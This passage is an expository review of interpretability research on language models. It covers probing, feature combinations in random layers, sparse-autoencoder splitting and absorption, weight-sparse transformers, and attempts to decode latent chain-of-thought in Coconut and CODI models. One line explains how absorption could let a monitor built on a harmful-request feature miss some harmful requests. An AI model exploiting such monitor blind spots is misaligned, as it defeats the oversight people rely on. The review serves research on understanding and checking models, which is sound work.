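When only A is active, the weight on B makes no difference, so neurons whose two weights have the same sign behave like neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. Dividing the difference between the two groups by 0.47 gives a reading of 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons. With 3,000 neurons, it is typically about 0.05 when only one feature is active.

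A layer with 1,000 input features has 499,500 pairs of features. A probe can detect combinations of these pairs in a random layer, even though nobody trained the layer to compute them and no later layer uses them. Detecting "in French and mentions a dog" with a probe in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that combination. The layer may need to be very wide to guarantee that every pair can be detected, but researchers usually test only a few.

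This may explain an odd finding by Marks, cited by Hänni and colleagues, that linear probes on real language models can detect "one or the other, but not both" (XOR) for arbitrary pairs of concepts. If features A and B are each 0 or 1, their XOR equals A + B − 2(A AND B), so a linear probe can read it whenever linear probes can read A, B and A AND B.

The next layer may also be unable to use a feature that a probe detects. A probe can succeed if some boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones, however narrow the gap. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can both pass this test even when no further layer of ReLU neurons makes their AND separable. They therefore prefer a stricter test that requires the readout to be close to 1 whenever the feature is present and close to 0 whenever it is absent.

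### From decodable to explained

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The layer represents the feature | Some decoder predicts it better than a guess that ignores the hidden vector |
| The feature is accessible | A stated type of decoder recovers its value to a stated accuracy |
| The method has identified the feature | It finds the feature's own direction |
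| The reconstruction is a working substitute | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the hidden vector |
| The model uses the feature | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| The account explains the computation | It correctly predicts the effects of changes that it wasn't fitted to |

The pairwise ANDs in a random layer support only the first two claims. At the other end is a circuit that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found in a small OpenAI model trained on Python code. The model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and it does so in three steps:

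1. The embedding of an opening bracket marks its position.
2. An attention head averages these marks over the text so far, as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested.
3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold and favours the double bracket if it is high enough.

Because the second step takes an average, not a count, the same nesting should look shallower in a longer text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. A model using this circuit should therefore fail to close long nested lists correctly. The model did fail, even with the rest of the network intact, and so did dense models of similar ability.

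The six claims don't form a strict sequence. For example, Korznikov and colleagues could use some barely trained dictionaries to edit a model's behaviour as well as with fully trained ones, though the barely trained ones probably hadn't found the right directions. But Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with random directions did much worse than trained ones on a harder test, which used a specific circuit in a language model.

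The variance a direction explains is also a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split the vector for a concept into a combination of a few directions that strongly affect which tokens the model produces, and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. If the result holds more widely, a dictionary could explain over 90% of the variance and still miss the part that most affects the model's output.

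A convincing description of a direction in words does not by itself support any of the six claims. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of BERT, an earlier language model. According to Shi and colleagues, people found a pattern in 80% of these sets, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Nearby vectors tend to come from similar sentences, so the top examples for almost any direction have something in common.

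### Splitting and absorption

Researchers using sparse autoencoders don't have to name a feature in advance, but the dictionaries can divide the model's features in misleading ways. One known failure is feature splitting, as with the base64 entries described earlier. Those entries reflect real distinctions, but splitting also happens when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two.

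Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Which of the two names comes first is a yes-or-no property, but the dictionary spread it over at least ten entries, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. Switching off one of these entries would leave most of the property in place.

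The second failure, absorption, is harder to notice. A dictionary entry seems to represent a general feature but does not activate on some inputs that have it, because a more specific entry activates instead. In Gemma 2 2B, one entry activates on words that begin with S and closely matches a probe for the same property, but it does not activate on "short", which has its own entry. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" entry's contribution, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. No other entry had nearly as large an effect. The "short" entry therefore also encoded that the word begins with S.

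The sparsity penalty rewards this. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can lower the penalty while the reconstruction stays perfect. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $w_S$ and $w_{\text{short}}$ of length 1, and both are active at value 1 on the word "short". The dictionary could represent them in two ways:

| | Separate entries | Absorption |
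|---|---|---|
| First entry reads | $w_S \cdot h$ | $(w_S - w_{\text{short}}) \cdot h$ |
| Second entry's direction | $w_{\text{short}}$ | $w_{\text{short}} + w_S$ |
| Values on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Sum of values on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the hidden vector exactly for "sun" and "short", but absorption halves the sum of values on "short". If the penalty multiplies each value by the length of its direction, absorption reduces the penalty on "short" from 2 to 1.41, so it still has the lower loss.

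Looking at the examples that activate an entry won't reveal absorption, because the missing cases are not among them. For instance, a monitor based on an entry for harmful requests could miss a kind of harmful request that has its own entry. Chanin and colleagues measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. These figures cover only first letters and depend on hand-set thresholds. Smaller dictionaries, however, tend to merge correlated features into one entry.

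When researchers know which property they want, an ordinary probe is often the better tool. Shi and colleagues cite comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on dictionary entries did worse on average than logistic regression. This held when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were noisy or the kind of text changed. Dictionaries are more useful for finding properties nobody thought to look for.

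### Training models that need less decoding

Developers could instead train models that are easier to read from the start. Making the activations sparse is not enough, because neurons stayed polysemantic even in the Anthropic models described earlier, where only one neuron could be active at a time.

Gao and colleagues made the weights sparse instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero, a much milder limit than the one on the weights.

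To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss below a fixed level, and called the remaining connections a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same loss on general Python code. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark used only nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another detected whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string.

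With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models were easier to read but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Some parts of these circuits had a single meaning on the task but several on Python code in general.

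*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that this was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

Weight-sparse models have to be trained from scratch, so the method doesn't directly help with reading an existing model's internals. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' hidden vectors at each layer. They describe the results as preliminary.

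### What researchers can read from latent thoughts

Latent thoughts replace text that people could have read, so it matters whether researchers can recover the reasoning from the vectors. Most attempts have used Coconut or CODI. CODI trains one model both as a teacher, which writes out its reasoning, and as a student, which computes a fixed number of latent thoughts before answering. Training makes the student's hidden vector just before the answer more like the teacher's.

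Dilgren and Wiegreffe, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, searched for complete solutions in the thoughts of GPT-2 models trained on grade-school math problems. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They used the logit lens to list the ten most probable tokens at each thought. Starting from the answer, 70, they looked for 30 and 40 in earlier lists, then for the numbers that produce 30 and 40. They counted a solution as found if every number appeared in a possible order.

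| Search | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, using only the latent thoughts | 65% | 8% |
| Correct answers, also allowing numbers from the question | 93% | 71% |
| Wrong answers, also allowing numbers from the question | 36% | 24% |
| Solutions to other problems, best of five | 7% | 2% |

CODI's thoughts rarely contained the numbers given in the question, so the stricter search nearly always failed. The looser search is reasonable, but for Carmen's problem it needs to find only 30 and 40, the intermediate values that lead to 70. The last row shows that the lists don't contain arbitrary numbers. A more demanding control would use wrong solutions built from the numbers in the same question.

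The search also worked less well on longer problems. For Coconut's correct answers, it found 99% of two-step solutions but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI, the figures were 85% and 20%. There were few five-step problems. Some failures also came from the method, because the logit lens shows single tokens and can miss a number that spans several tokens. A model may also use a valid solution that isn't on the researchers' list.

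The wrong answers are the most relevant to reasoning in superposition. In about a third of Coconut's wrong answers, the correct solution was readable in the thoughts, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that the model encoded a wrong solution more strongly. The same series of thoughts seems to hold two candidate solutions, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't test whether later steps used the weaker one.

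### Thoughts that decode but do nothing

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a case in which decoding alone would have been misleading. They trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent thoughts on chains of arithmetic modulo 50. The model receives three numbers, multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1 again. For 6, 7 and 2, the intermediate value is 43 and the final value is 87, so the answer is 37, the remainder after dividing by 50.

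The logit lens showed the intermediate value at all six thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. A linear probe also found it at all six, with confidence close to 1. These results could suggest that the model uses all six thoughts to hold the number.

Liang and Pan then changed the second input, which gave the model the wrong intermediate value. They copied hidden vectors from the original run into the changed run, one position at a time, and checked whether the correct answer returned. Copying the vector at the marker before the first thought restored up to 100% of the answers. Copying the first thought restored about 80%, and copying the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers. Copying the later thoughts restored none, although the intermediate value was just as readable there. The later thoughts seem to hold leftover copies of the value, at least when tested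 one at a time.

The third input didn't pass through the thoughts. When Liang and Pan changed it, copying any of the thoughts restored none of the answers, while copying the vector at the answer position restored all of them. The model combined an early intermediate value with a number directly from the question.

The thoughts contained less of the calculation as the chains grew longer. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Accuracy on sequences of up to 32 tokens depended heavily on the divisor:

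| Divisor | Written chain of thought | CODI | No intermediate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much of the early calculation still affects the answer. With a divisor of 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of what came before no longer matters. With a prime divisor, multiplying by any number in the task keeps different values different, so every earlier step affects the answer. CODI did well only where most of the chain could be ignored. With a divisor of 41, the last intermediate value was no longer readable either.

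A larger CODI model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, had latent thoughts that could be decoded and that affected its answers. Researchers gave it three-step problems, such as one in which a team of 3 recruits 5 people and each member then recruits 2 more. They could decode the two intermediate values, 8 and 16, from the third and fifth latent vectors. Accuracy fell when they replaced either vector with an average from problems with different intermediate values. It did not change when the average came from problems with the same values, so the number itself mattered. Replacing other vectors in either way had no effect.

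Even these latent thoughts accounted for only part of the model's accuracy. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact question. On grade-school math, the same model scored 41.6% with latent thoughts and 36.7% when it answered immediately.

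Researchers therefore need to remove or replace a thought as well as decode it, and the replacement should be specific, because random noise can lower accuracy just by disrupting the model. If replacing "8" with "9" in a thought changes the answer to what 9 would give, the model is using that number. These arithmetic experiments looked for the steps of a single calculation, so none of them replaced one of several competing candidates, as a test for reasoning in superposition would.

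Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which probably makes their thoughts easier to read. When Liang and Pan removed both the training on written solutions and the training to match the teacher's hidden vector, the readable intermediate values disappeared. The values remained when they removed only the training to match the teacher's vector. The logit lens might therefore show much less in a model that learned latent reasoning purely from rewards for correct answers.

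As of October 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that a deployed frontier model reasons with latent thoughts. This is weak evidence that no deployed frontier model does, because developers don't publish full details of their models.
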